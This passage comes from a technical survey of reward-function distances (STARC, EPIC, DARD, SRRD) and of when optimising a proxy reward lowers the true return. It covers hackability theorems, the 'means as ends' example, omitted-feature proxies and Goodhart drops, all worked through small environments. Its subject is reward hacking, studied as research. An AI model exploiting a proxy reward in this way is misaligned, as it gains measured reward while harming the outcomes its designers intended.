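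### Which losses the distance limits

STARC's guarantees concern worst-case regret. Suppose the agent changes from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ and its proxy return does not fall. The worst-case regret is the largest loss of true return that any such change can cause, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst true returns. This is broader than the measure of a proxy's harm that most people would use, which is the true return lost at the proxy's optimum.

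At $b=2$ the two measures differ widely. The proxy's optimum is to go to B and stay, so the loss there is zero. But an agent that leaves A with probability 0.8 at each step and then stays in B has a true return of $\tfrac89$ and a proxy return of $\tfrac83$. Cycling forever has the same proxy return but a true return of 0. An optimiser that only checks that the proxy return has not fallen could therefore switch from leaving A with probability 0.8 to cycling and lose $\tfrac89$ of the true range, the largest loss that any such change can cause at this bonus.

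| Bonus $b$ | Projected angle | True loss at the proxy's optimum | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 31° | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.7° | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 37° | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 61° | 0 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 73° | anything from 0 to 1 (a tie) | 1 |
| 4 | 80.5° | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows that a smaller angle does not guarantee better behaviour from the trained agent. A penalty of 1.1 for leaving A makes it optimal to stay there forever, which loses everything, yet this proxy is closer to $R_0$ than the bonus of 1, whose optimal policy is correct. This happens because the true reward lies nearer to one side of its cone than to the other.

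Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds. For every STARC distance $d$ there are positive constants $L$ and $U$, fixed by the environment and the choice of distance, such that for any true reward $R_0$ and proxy $R$,

$$L \cdot d(R_0,R) \;\le\; \text{worst-case regret} \;\le\; U \cdot d(R_0,R).$$

The upper bound follows from comparing returns under the two normalised rewards. If matching entries of the two rewards differ by at most $\delta$, then any policy's returns under them differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. A policy change that does not lower the proxy return can therefore lower the normalised true return by at most twice that amount, because the returns of the old and new policies can each differ by that much. Multiplying by the length of the true reward's canonical form converts this bound to the original units. At $b=0.1$ the largest difference between entries is 0.051, so the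 loss is at most $2 \times 2 \times 0.051 \times 0.84 \approx 0.17$.

The lower bound uses a ball inside the occupancy polytope and the diameter of that ball along which the proxy return stays constant. The policies at the two ends of this diameter have the same proxy return, but their true returns differ by the length of the canonical true reward, times the diameter, times the sine of the projected angle. The largest circle that fits in the triangle has a diameter of about 0.96, so at $b=0.1$ some harmful change must lose at least $0.84 \times 0.96 \times 0.065 \approx 0.05$. The actual worst case, 0.12, lies between the two bounds. At $b=2$ the lower bound is 0.70, but the upper bound is 1.9, which is useless because no loss can exceed the whole range of true returns.

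A large distance is therefore never a false alarm about worst-case regret, and a small one is never a false reassurance, up to the constants. It also follows that any other distance with both properties is essentially the same. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ both have such bounds, then

$$L_1 d_1 \le \text{worst-case regret} \le U_2 d_2,$$

so $d_1 \le (U_2/L_1)\, d_2$, and swapping the two gives the reverse inequality. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC metrics substantially. That is right for this definition of regret and if constant factors don't matter. For someone who has to decide whether a particular proxy is safe, constant factors matter a great deal.

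### Distances that ignore the environment, or use part of it

The first distance of this kind was EPIC, the equivalent-policy invariant comparison of Gleave and colleagues. It removes shaping by adjusting each reward with averages. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for leaving state $x$ when the action and the next state are independent draws from chosen distributions, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over states. EPIC's canonical form is

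$$R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar m.$$

If a potential raises the reward for entering $s'$, it lowers $m(s')$ by a matching amount, so the term $\gamma\, m(s')$ cancels the increase. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and returns $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. When both steps use the same distributions, this distance equals the sine of half the angle between the canonical rewards, with each transition weighted by how often it occurs.

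EPIC ignores the transition probabilities, so it does not remove the effect of redistribution and counts rewards for transitions that cannot happen. Skalse and colleagues use this to construct a counterexample in any environment by shrinking two opposite rewards and adding the same large, undetectable term to both. In the two-state environment, for example, "stay" in A never leads to B. Suppose we assign that impossible transition a reward of 100 under both $R_0$ and $-R_0$. This changes no policy's return, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders, but with uniform coverage the EPIC distance between them is only 0.013.

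EPIC does come with an upper bound on regret, and the counterexample doesn't contradict it. Gleave and colleagues prove that using the optimal policy for $R_B$ in place of the one for $R_A$ loses at most

$$\frac{16K}{1-\gamma}\,\|R_A\|_2\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where $K$ is large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound grows with the size of the reward, which the added 100 inflates, while the range of true returns stays at 1. Even without such tricks it is loose. With uniform coverage in the two-state environment, $K$ is 8 and the factor in front of $\|R_A\|_2$ is 256. Skalse and colleagues extend this kind of bound to every change that doesn't lower the proxy return, but argue that a loss means little unless one compares it with the total amount at stake.

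EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment. For example, suppose one reward gives 1 when a particular action in a particular state leads to $s_1$ and 0.1 when it leads to $s_2$, the other swaps these two numbers, and both give 0 everywhere else. Both rewards favour taking that action as often as possible, whatever the transition probabilities.

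Still, there is a good reason to ignore the dynamics, because a transition that is impossible during training may become possible at deployment. EPIC's bound for optimal policies holds under any transition probabilities, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions those policies make. On the slippery floor of the previous section, the redistributed reward has the same policy ordering as $R_0$, so every STARC distance between them is zero. Once the repair turns it into $R_{10}$, the projected angle rises to 94 degrees. The EPIC distance, with uniform coverage, is 0.63 before and after the repair. EPIC would have been more useful to someone who had to choose a reward before knowing about the repair.

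Skalse and colleagues reply that one can use the transition probabilities of the deployment environment, or samples from it. This answers the objection only when that environment is available. Without it, no distance can bound regret both from above and from below. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect, so optimizing any reward causes no loss.

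Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, objected to EPIC for a more practical reason. A neural network that has learned a reward from data has never seen a home robot teleport across a room, so its output for that transition is arbitrary, and EPIC averages over many such outputs. Their dynamics-aware reward distance, DARD, keeps EPIC's structure but draws next states from a model of the environment. Let $n(x)$ be the average reward for leaving state $x$ when the model supplies the next state, and let $k(s,s')$ be the average reward for going from a state that can follow $s$ to a state that can follow $s'$. DARD's canonical form is

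$$R(s,a,s') - n(s) + \gamma\, n(s') - \gamma\, k(s,s').$$ In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robotic arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did when the rewards were learned.

The last term of DARD can still involve impossible transitions, because the two states that $k(s,s')$ pairs may not be linked by any action. DARD also does not remove redistribution, and Wulfe and colleagues derive no regret bound. Skalse and colleagues add that the DARD formula is not a form of shaping, so the transformed reward may order policies differently from the original, and applying the formula twice can give a different result from applying it once.

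Their counterexample has three states in a ring, where every action moves the agent to the next state. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy therefore gets the same return under both, but their DARD distance is positive. The positive distance depends on comparing the rewards over all pairs of states. Wulfe and colleagues' definition also permits a coverage distribution that contains only possible transitions, and with that distribution both rewards in the ring would be zero throughout.

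### How well the distances track regret in random environments

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances, built from different combinations of canonical form, normalisation and final metric. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They also took 16 steps along the line from one random reward to another to obtain pairs at many distances, because two random rewards are usually nearly perpendicular. This gave 49,152 pairs.

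| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| No canonical form, L2 norm | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC (levelling), L2 norm | 0.856 |
| STARC (levelling), L1 norm | 0.873 |

The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the L1 norm adds up absolute values. Levelling used the uniformly random policy. The experiment left out the orthogonal projection because it required too much computation for so many pairs.

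The choice of norm matters almost as much as the canonical form. With one pair of norms, DARD's canonical form reached a correlation of 0.861, slightly above STARC with the L2 norm. The top score, 0.876, went to a variant that removes shaping by levelling but does not average over next states, so it is not a STARC metric. It measures distance with a norm weighted by transition probabilities, which ignores impossible transitions and may have much the same effect as averaging. The stronger argument for levelling with the average is that its correlation stayed between 0.71 and 0.87 across all the normalised versions, while that of EPIC's canonical form ranged from 0.05 to 0.83. Without normalisation, every distance performed badly, and levelling scored at most 0.17.

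"Regret" has a narrower meaning in this experiment than in the theorems. Skalse and colleagues took the optimal policy for each reward, measured its loss under the other reward as a fraction of the range, and averaged the two losses. By that measure the regret between $R_0$ and $R_2$ is zero, because settling in B is optimal for both, even though they are 61 degrees apart. So the correlations don't test the two bounds. They show that the angle is also a decent guide to losses at the optimum, at least for rewards made of random numbers. The errors people make when they write or learn rewards are unlikely to be random in this way.

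### Rewards known only on sampled transitions

All of these distances need reward values for many transitions, but a dataset may contain few of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a $10 \times 10$ grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between its cells. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

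The usual way to estimate EPIC's averages is to add up the rewards of the transitions in the sample and divide by the number there would be if none were missing, so missing transitions distort the result. Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated this with eight states and a constant reward with random shaping added, whose canonical value should always be about 0. The estimate's standard deviation was 0 with every transition present, 2.84 with a third missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

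Their sparsity resilient reward distance, SRRD, uses averages that follow the sampled transitions. Let $S_1$ be the states that follow $s'$ and $S_2$ the non-terminal states that follow $s$. Let $S_3$ be the starting states of all sampled transitions and $S_4$ the states that follow them. Write $q(X,Y)$ for the average reward on transitions from $X$ to $Y$. A first attempt,

$$R(s,a,s') - q(s,S_2) + \gamma\, q(s',S_1) - \gamma\, q(S_3,S_4),$$

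uses only transitions that can occur, but some shaping survives because the four groups of states have different average potentials. SRRD cancels the remainder by adding

$$\gamma^2 q(S_1,S_5) - \gamma\, q(S_2,S_6) + \gamma\, q(S_3,S_6) - \gamma^2 q(S_4,S_5),$$

where $S_5$ follows $S_1$ and $S_6$ follows $S_2$. The last two terms ask for transitions between unrelated states, and the data may lack many of these. But $S_3$ includes everything in $S_2$, and $S_4$ includes everything in $S_1$, so at least some of the required transitions should be present. SRRD then uses the same correlation as EPIC. Like EPIC and DARD it targets shaping and scaling, not redistribution, and Nyanhongo and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret for it.

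They also object to STARC's levelling. STARC is meant to avoid training a policy, but the levelling requires the value of a policy from every state. Calculating this iteratively can take about as much computation as solving for the best policy in a small environment. The objection is fair, but estimating the value of one fixed policy doesn't require a search for good behaviour, and a failed search was the main reason for distrusting the rollout method. In their own experiments, which ranged from grid worlds to StarCraft II and hospital records, SRRD placed rewards inferred from the same agent closer together, and rewards from different agents farther apart, than the earlier distances did. This is useful for grouping agents by behaviour, but it doesn't show how much true return would be lost by optimising a proxy.

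### Distances for a particular use

A single distance has to serve every purpose, and it is too strict for most of them. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from the intended use, which they describe by a set of possible outputs and a loss $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ that measures how bad it is to choose output $x$ when the true reward is $r$. For planning in a given environment, the output is a policy and the loss is its regret. For judging how much better one policy is than another, the output is a number and the loss is its error.

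The two-state example shows how much a proxy's quality depends on its use. If we only plan to optimise $R_b$ fully at $\gamma=0.5$, every bonus strictly between $-1$ and 3 is as good as the true reward. But if we want to report how much better settling in B is than cycling, $R_2$ gives $\tfrac13$ when the correct answer is 1. The loss in this second use depends on the scale of the reward, which STARC deliberately discards.

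When the feedback leaves several candidate rewards, Lazzati and Metelli choose the output whose worst loss over all candidates is smallest. Suppose there is a single decision among three actions. The candidates are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.9, 1, 0)$, which have different optimal actions. A framework that asks only whether the candidates agree would give up here, but always taking the first action loses at most 0.1. Taking it with probability $\tfrac{10}{11}$ and otherwise the second action lowers the worst loss to $\tfrac1{11}$. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest equal probabilities for the mixture, but that would lose $\tfrac12$ under the first candidate.)

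Distances between rewards reappear as a special case, where the output is a reward and the loss is its distance from the true reward. The best choice is then the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the candidates. This centre may not be a candidate, so the safest reward to report can be one that the feedback has already ruled out.

Another approach uses the size of the improvement the optimiser has achieved. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, in a task of $H$ steps, the true return rises by at least the gain in proxy return minus $2H$ times the largest difference between the two rewards at any state-action pair. With discounting, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$. At $b=0.1$ the deduction is $2 \times 2 \times 0.1 = 0.4$. Moving from always staying in A to settling in B raises the proxy return by 1.1, so the true return must rise by at least 0.7, and it actually rises by 1. At $b=2$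 the deduction is 8, more than the proxy's whole range of 3, so the bound can never confirm an improvement. The bound also counts harmless shaping as error unless one removes it first.

### Small angles and large losses

STARC's constants depend on the environment and can be very poor. In the two-state environment, a proxy must be at least 29 degrees from $R_0$ before its optimal policy can lose all of the achievable true reward. In other environments, a much smaller angle is enough.

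*Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), presents an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) in which a designer slightly confuses means with ends. The example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward $-1$, and a terminal goal with a large reward $M$. From the common state, the action "move" reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$. From the instrumental goal, "move" leads to the terminal goal, which always leads back to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal. The measure of success is the long-run average reward.

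The best policy always moves on. With $M=20$ and $\epsilon=\tfrac1{15}$, it spends $\tfrac{15}{17}$ of its time in the common state and $\tfrac1{17}$ at each goal, so its average reward is $\tfrac{19}{17}$, or about 1.12, per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average reward of $-1$ per step.

Now suppose the proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward of $x$ instead of $-1$, because reaching it signals progress. Staying there earns $x$ per step and moving on earns $(20+x)/17$, so staying becomes optimal once $x$ exceeds 1.25. Marklund and colleagues draw this in the plane of state frequencies. The achievable set is a flat triangle, because no policy can spend more than $\tfrac1{17}$ of its time at the terminal goal. The true reward and the line at which the optimal corner changes both point almost straight up. At $x=1.25$, the proxy is only 5.6 degrees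 from the true reward. With $M=1000$ and $\epsilon=\tfrac1{1000}$, a proxy with $x=1$ is a tenth of a degree from the true reward, but its optimal policy earns the least true reward possible.

Their theorem covers proxies of the form $(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$, up to scaling and a constant, where $r$ is the true reward and $V_*(s)$ is the advantage, in total future reward, of being in state $s$. For any fixed degree of confusion $\beta$, however small, the proxy's best policy is the worst one under $r$ when $M is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. Potential shaping also rewards the agent for reaching promising states, but it subtracts that reward when the agent leaves, whereas this proxy adds it again at every step.

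The mistake is easy to make when learning from human choices. People prefer a run that ends somewhere promising, but a common method assumes that they compare only the rewards within each run. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single transitions from the same state and judge them by future prospects, this method learns $V_*$ instead of $r$, even with unlimited data. In the three-state example, this substitution alone makes the worst policy optimal when $\epsilon = \tfrac1{15}$ and $M$ exceeds about 1.08. Van Roy's notes connect this to an agent trained on human choices in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the agent stopped at the top of the ladder.

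The tiny angle in this example is between state rewards, however, and STARC would have caught the problem by canonicalising the rewards before comparing them. The agent's actions at the terminal goal don't matter, so shaping can move the reward of 1000 back to the decisions that lead there. The chance of success is one in a thousand, so that reward is worth only about 1 at the common state. What remains after shaping is about as small as the designer's mistake. If we project the same two rewards onto the differences between state-action frequencies, the angle between them is almost exactly 90 degrees.

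This defence fails if the example changes slightly. Suppose the terminal goal gives a reward of 1000 for only one of its two actions and nothing for the other, and both actions still lead back to the common state. Shaping cannot remove the difference between two actions in the same state, so the canonical reward now has a huge component that concerns a choice the agent rarely faces. The projected angle between the true reward and the proxy falls to about 0.13 degrees, but the proxy's optimal policy still stays at the instrumental goal forever and gets the worst possible true return. The same happens with discounting if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. STARC's upper bound applies in that case, but its constant must be above 400 per radian. In the two-state environment, a constant slightly above 2 is enough for the proxies in the table.

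An angle of a fraction of a degree is therefore not evidence of safety until someone has worked out the constant for the environment. The constant is likely to be large wherever the true reward depends mostly on rare, high-stakes decisions.

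## Checking whether improving the proxy can lower the true return

When nobody knows the constant that converts an angle into a loss, a designer can still ask whether any change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues call two rewards a hackable pair, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

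$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The proxy and true reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. The definition covers every pair of policies because training is unpredictable, and an optimiser may pass through policies far from optimal or stop at one.

A pair of rewards is trivially unhackable if both order the policies the same way, or if one gives every policy in the set the same return. In any other unhackable pair, at least one reward gives equal returns to two policies that the other ranks strictly. If only one of the rewards has these extra ties, it is a simplification of the other. A simplification keeps all of the other reward's ties and replaces some of its strict rankings with ties, but reverses none of them.

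In the two-state environment with a bonus of $b=2$ for leaving A, the deterministic policies have these returns:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 0 |
| Go to B and stay | 1 | 3 |
| Cycle for ever | 0 | $\tfrac83$ |

The two rewards don't rank any two of these policies in opposite orders. The true reward is a simplification of the proxy here, because it ties staying with cycling and the proxy doesn't. At $b=3$ the proxy ties cycling with settling in B but ranks cycling above staying, so the two rewards are unhackable although neither simplifies the other. At $b=4$ the proxy ranks cycling above settling in B, so the rewards are hackable even on these three policies.

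Skalse and colleagues also give the example of a robot that can clean any subset of three rooms, the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom equally is unhackable over these subsets. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally is unhackable if the attic is truly worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. Whether a proxy can safely leave out a detail therefore depends on how the omitted amounts add up across rooms, which is hard to judge by looking at the reward.

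### Why randomised policies leave no room for exceptions

The proxy with $b=2$ passes the test only because the table leaves out randomised policies. An agent that flips a coin at the start, then either stays in A or settles in B, has a true return of 0.5 and a proxy return of 1.5. Switching to cycling raises the proxy return to $\tfrac83$ and lowers the true return to 0. (A memoryless agent that leaves A with probability $\tfrac13$ has the same returns as the coin-flipper, so the reversal doesn't depend on memory.)

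The problem remains with a smaller bonus. At $b=0.1$, an agent that settles in B with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays in A has a proxy return of 0.11 and a true return of 0.1. Switching to cycling raises the proxy return to 0.13 but lowers the true return to 0.

The same thing happens in every environment. Let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be the normalised projections of the true reward and the proxy, as in the previous section, with an angle $\theta$ between them, and suppose neither is zero. Now move the occupancy measure a small distance in the direction $d = e_1 - e_0$. The rates of change of the two returns have the signs of

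$$e_1 \cdot d = 1 - \cos\theta \quad\text{and}\quad e_0 \cdot d = \cos\theta - 1.$$

Unless $\theta$ is zero, the proxy return rises and the true return falls. As in the earlier argument about policy orderings, a small enough step is possible from any policy that takes every action with positive probability, because its occupancy measure is in the interior of the polytope. In the triangle, the level lines of the two returns cross at such a point, and one of the wedges between them contains policies with a higher proxy return and a lower true return. The wedge disappears only if the level lines coincide and both returns increase in the same direction.

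Skalse and colleagues consider any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a policy and all policies close enough to it. They prove that two non-constant rewards are unhackable on such a set only if they order its policies identically. Checking for hackability on the set of all policies therefore requires no search, because a pair of rewards is hackable unless one canonical form is zero or the projected angle is zero.

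### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

One might hope to escape by ignoring bad policies, since a competent learner wouldn't settle on them, or by ignoring very random ones. Neither restriction works. Take $b=2$ and compare two agents:

- the first leaves A with probability 0.99 at each step and always stays in B;
- the second always leaves A, but also leaves B with probability 0.01.

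Both agents take one particular action at least 99% of the time in each state, and both get a proxy return within 1% of the maximum of 3. Switching from the first agent to the second raises the proxy return from 2.985 to 2.995 and lowers the true return from 0.995 to 0.985.

Both returns are linear, so moving in the direction $d$ changes them in the same way from any starting point. If a reversal exists anywhere in the polytope, a smaller copy of it therefore exists in any part that has an interior. The policies within $\epsilon$ of the best proxy return form such a part, bounded by a level line of the proxy, and nearly deterministic policies fill a small region around each corner. Restricting the comparison to either set therefore doesn't eliminate reversals. It does make the largest loss smaller in this example, because the policy that maximizes the proxy also maximizes the true return.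 At $b=4$, the policies that nearly maximize the proxy are close to cycling, so restricting the comparison to them excludes the good policies.

An infinite set with no interior can have no reversals. One example is the set containing settling in B and every start-of-run mixture of always staying and cycling. At $b=2$, the mixtures all have a true return of 0 and a proxy return of at most $\tfrac83$, while settling in B has a higher true return of 1 and a higher proxy return of 3. Adding the mixtures of staying and settling in B brings back the reversal from the coin-flipper to cycling. Skalse and colleagues give a similar pair of examples and leave open the general case of infinite sets without interior.

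### Finite sets of policies

A finite set of policies usually allows a non-trivial unhackable proxy. The proof starts with any non-constant reward and gradually turns it until it points in the opposite direction, which reverses every strict preference. Returns change continuously along the way, so two policies must tie before their order can reverse. When the ordering first changes, no preference has reversed yet, so the reward at that moment is unhackable with respect to the original but orders the policies differently.

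For the three distinct deterministic behaviours in the example, this happens in the plane of reward cones. The first coordinate is the advantage of settling in B over always staying, and the second is the advantage of cycling over always staying. $R_2$ is at $(3, \tfrac83)$. Turning it one way leads to the direction of $R_0$, where cycling ties with staying, and turning it the other way leads to the direction of $R_3$, where cycling ties with settling in B. $R_0$ and $R_3$ each form an unhackable pair with $R_2$ on these three policies.

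The turning reward must not make all the policies tie, since that would be trivial. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* assumes that two distinct occupancy measures are enough to avoid this, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the measures must also not all lie on one line. With only two policies, every non-constant reward ranks one above the other, so two such rewards either agree or are hackable. If there are three policies whose occupancy measures aren't on one line, a reward must satisfy two independent conditions to make them all tie, and a path can go around the rewards that satisfy both.

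The theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but it doesn't help much in checking a particular proxy. If the true returns of a short list of candidate policies are known, one can sort the policies by proxy return and check that the true return never falls as the proxy return rises. This check covers only the listed policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for instance, proves that a proxy and the true reward are not hackable on a set of two policies, the one that optimises the proxy and a reference policy. This rules out a fall in true return between those two policies when the proxy return rises, but it doesn't cover the intermediate policies that training produces.

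### When a simplification exists

A simplification has to keep every tie in the original reward, which makes it harder to find. Let $D$ be the number of independent directions in which the occupancy measures of a finite set of policies differ. Take the differences between policies that tie under the original reward, and let $D'$ be the number of independent directions among those. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

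$$D' \le D - 2.$$

A reward that keeps the ties must be perpendicular to all $D'$ directions, so $D-D'$ dimensions remain. If only one remains, every such reward is a multiple of the original and gives the same ordering, the reverse ordering or a tie between all policies. If at least two remain, one can rotate the original reward towards its opposite within those dimensions and stop at the first new tie.

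(The theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* counts independent occupancy measures instead of independent differences. This makes $D$ one too large, and the test would then accept rewards that have no simplification.)

The three deterministic behaviours span a plane, so $D=2$. $R_2$ has no ties, so $D'=0$ and it has simplifications, one of which is $R_0$. Staying and cycling tie under the true reward $R_0$, so $D'=1$ and $R_0$ has no simplifications. A designer who starts with $R_0$ can break that tie without creating a reversal, but cannot add another tie without giving all three policies the same return.

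If the agent starts in A or B with equal probability, there are four distinct deterministic behaviours, which still lie in a plane. Skalse and colleagues enumerated the orderings for this environment and found that only 12 of the 24 ways to rank four policies without ties come from a reward. This is because each of the six pairs of policies ties along a different line through the origin of the plane of rewards, and six such lines divide the plane into 12 sectors. Each sector has two edges, and one pair ties on each edge, so each ranking has two simplifications. Any further tie makes all four policies equal.

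### How much a reversal matters

Over all policies, a proxy with a bonus of 0.1 and one with a bonus of 100 are both hackable, though the first does little harm and the second makes cycling optimal. A hackable proxy can also have the same optimum as the true reward, as $R_2$ does.

The angle gives a rough idea of how common reversals are. Suppose a policy's occupancy measure can change in every direction, and all directions are equally likely. Then a share $\theta/180°$ of the small changes that raise the proxy return lower the true return. This share is 34% at $b=2$, where the angle is 61 degrees, and 2% at $b=0.1$. Optimisers don't choose directions at random, so these shares are not the probability that training will lower the true return.

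Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence against the proxy even if training would never find that policy. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change during training. Simple policies with these returns are more worrying, because the agent may find them early and lose them as training continues. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals in which the true return changes by less than some $\epsilon$, or weighting each reversal by its probability during training. The first suggestion leads back to the worst-case regret of the previous section, which is 0.12 at $b=0.1$.

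*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops such a tolerance for a related problem, in which the reward is correct but the agent plans with wrong transition probabilities. The true and wrong models then have different sets of achievable visit frequencies, so the argument from crossing level lines doesn't apply directly. The proof instead compares how the two returns change with the action probabilities. Where they don't increase in the same direction, a small step can raise one and lower the other. If they increase in the same direction throughout an open set of policies, all policies rank the same under both models. The impossibility theorem therefore also holds for wrong models, and the version for rewards is a special case.

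Some models pass if the check tolerates small disagreements. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for each action the model moves at most 0.001 of the probability to the wrong next states. At $\gamma = 0.9$, where the highest possible return is 10, the model and the true dynamics cannot rank two policies in opposite orders with both gaps in return above 0.09. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 9 out of a possible 100. Longer horizons therefore allow larger disagreements, even as a fraction of the highest possible return.

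From the theorem for rewards, Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". They are right about hackability, since a learned reward will almost never match the true ordering exactly, but it doesn't follow that such rewards can't be safely optimized, as $b=2$ shows. Their recommendation to validate a trained policy before deploying it is better supported, because a proxy that passes the strict test is practically unattainable.

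### Proxies that leave features out

People often leave things out of a reward because those things are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this case in a model without explicit policies. A state of the world is a list of attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. A resource constraint limits which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a lowest possible value, called its floor. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

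They first show that if optimisation converges to a best state for the proxy, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were above its floor, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, none of which can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose all four start at 5. Optimising revenue plus engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, so utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

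This loss is limited, but a second theorem gives conditions under which losses are unlimited. It concerns the set of states that, ignoring the floors, satisfy the resource constraint and have at least a given utility. If this set is closed and bounded for every utility level, then optimising any such proxy eventually takes utility below any chosen level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, there is some proxy for which this does not happen. Diminishing returns can satisfy the condition, for example when utility and cost are both sums over separate attributes, each attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive amount, and its marginal utility per unit of cost falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

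Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. Suppose utility is $x+y$, where $x$ is happiness and $y$ is beauty, subject to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and with neither attribute able to fall below zero. Maximising happiness alone leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. Utility therefore falls from 6 if the starting point is $(3,3)$, but rises from 4 if it is $(2,2)$. The condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimising the proxy does harm. If beauty could fall to $-10$, happiness would rise only to about 4.32 and utility would end near $-5.7$.

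The condition is too strong because it rules out any utility with a lower limit. Passing the utility $x+y$ through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1 leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and optimizing the proxy still leads to the same state. But the condition now fails, and no loss can exceed 1.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that, in every best feasible state, some omitted feature is above its floor. If this holds, optimising the proxy cannot reach a best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. It holds at $(3,3)$ and fails at $(2,2)$. Together with the first theorem, Actual Balance implies that complete optimisation leaves people worse off than when they started. The condition comes close to assuming this conclusion,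 but it turns a general worry into a claim about a particular feature that people can dispute or check.

The first theorem also depends on being able to trade any omitted attribute for one in the proxy, which many Markov decision processes don't allow. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the theorem relies heavily on the assumption that utility and cost rise with every attribute. Suppose the true reward in the two-state environment were 1 for leaving A plus 1 for staying in B. A proxy that omits "leaves A" still makes settling in B optimal, as the true reward does, because the agent has to leave A to get there. A proxy that omits "stays in B" makes cycling optimal, and the omitted feature falls to zero. The true return falls from 2 to $\tfrac43$, but it can't fall without limit because rewards are bounded and $\gamma < 1$.

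Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. In the polytope, this means allowing only policies with the same discounted totals of the omitted features. If the proxy has the right weights on the remaining features, the proxy and true returns differ by a constant across these policies, so raising one can't lower the other. But holding the omitted features fixed requires measuring them, and Neth points out that people usually leave features out because they are hard to measure. Holding them fixed can also be the wrong aim. Another NeurIPS reviewer imagined an agent that keeps cutting a growing tree to hold its height constant, because height is not in the agent's proxy.

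## Predicting when further optimisation hurts and deciding when to stop

A hackable proxy can still be worth optimising for a while. Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Applied to rewards, it predicts a Goodhart drop, in which the true return first rises and then falls as the agent optimises the proxy harder. Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop by the shape of the occupancy polytope and use this explanation to decide when to stop training.

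### Following the proxy to a boundary

Steepest ascent moves the occupancy measure in the available direction that raises the proxy return most per unit of distance. In the interior of the polytope, this is the direction of the projected proxy, so the true return also rises if the angle between the projected proxy and the projected true reward is below 90 degrees.

The path continues in the same direction until some entry of the occupancy measure reaches zero. No policy can visit a state-action pair a negative number of times, so the path has to turn. It then follows the boundary in the direction that still raises the proxy return fastest, and this direction may lower the true return.

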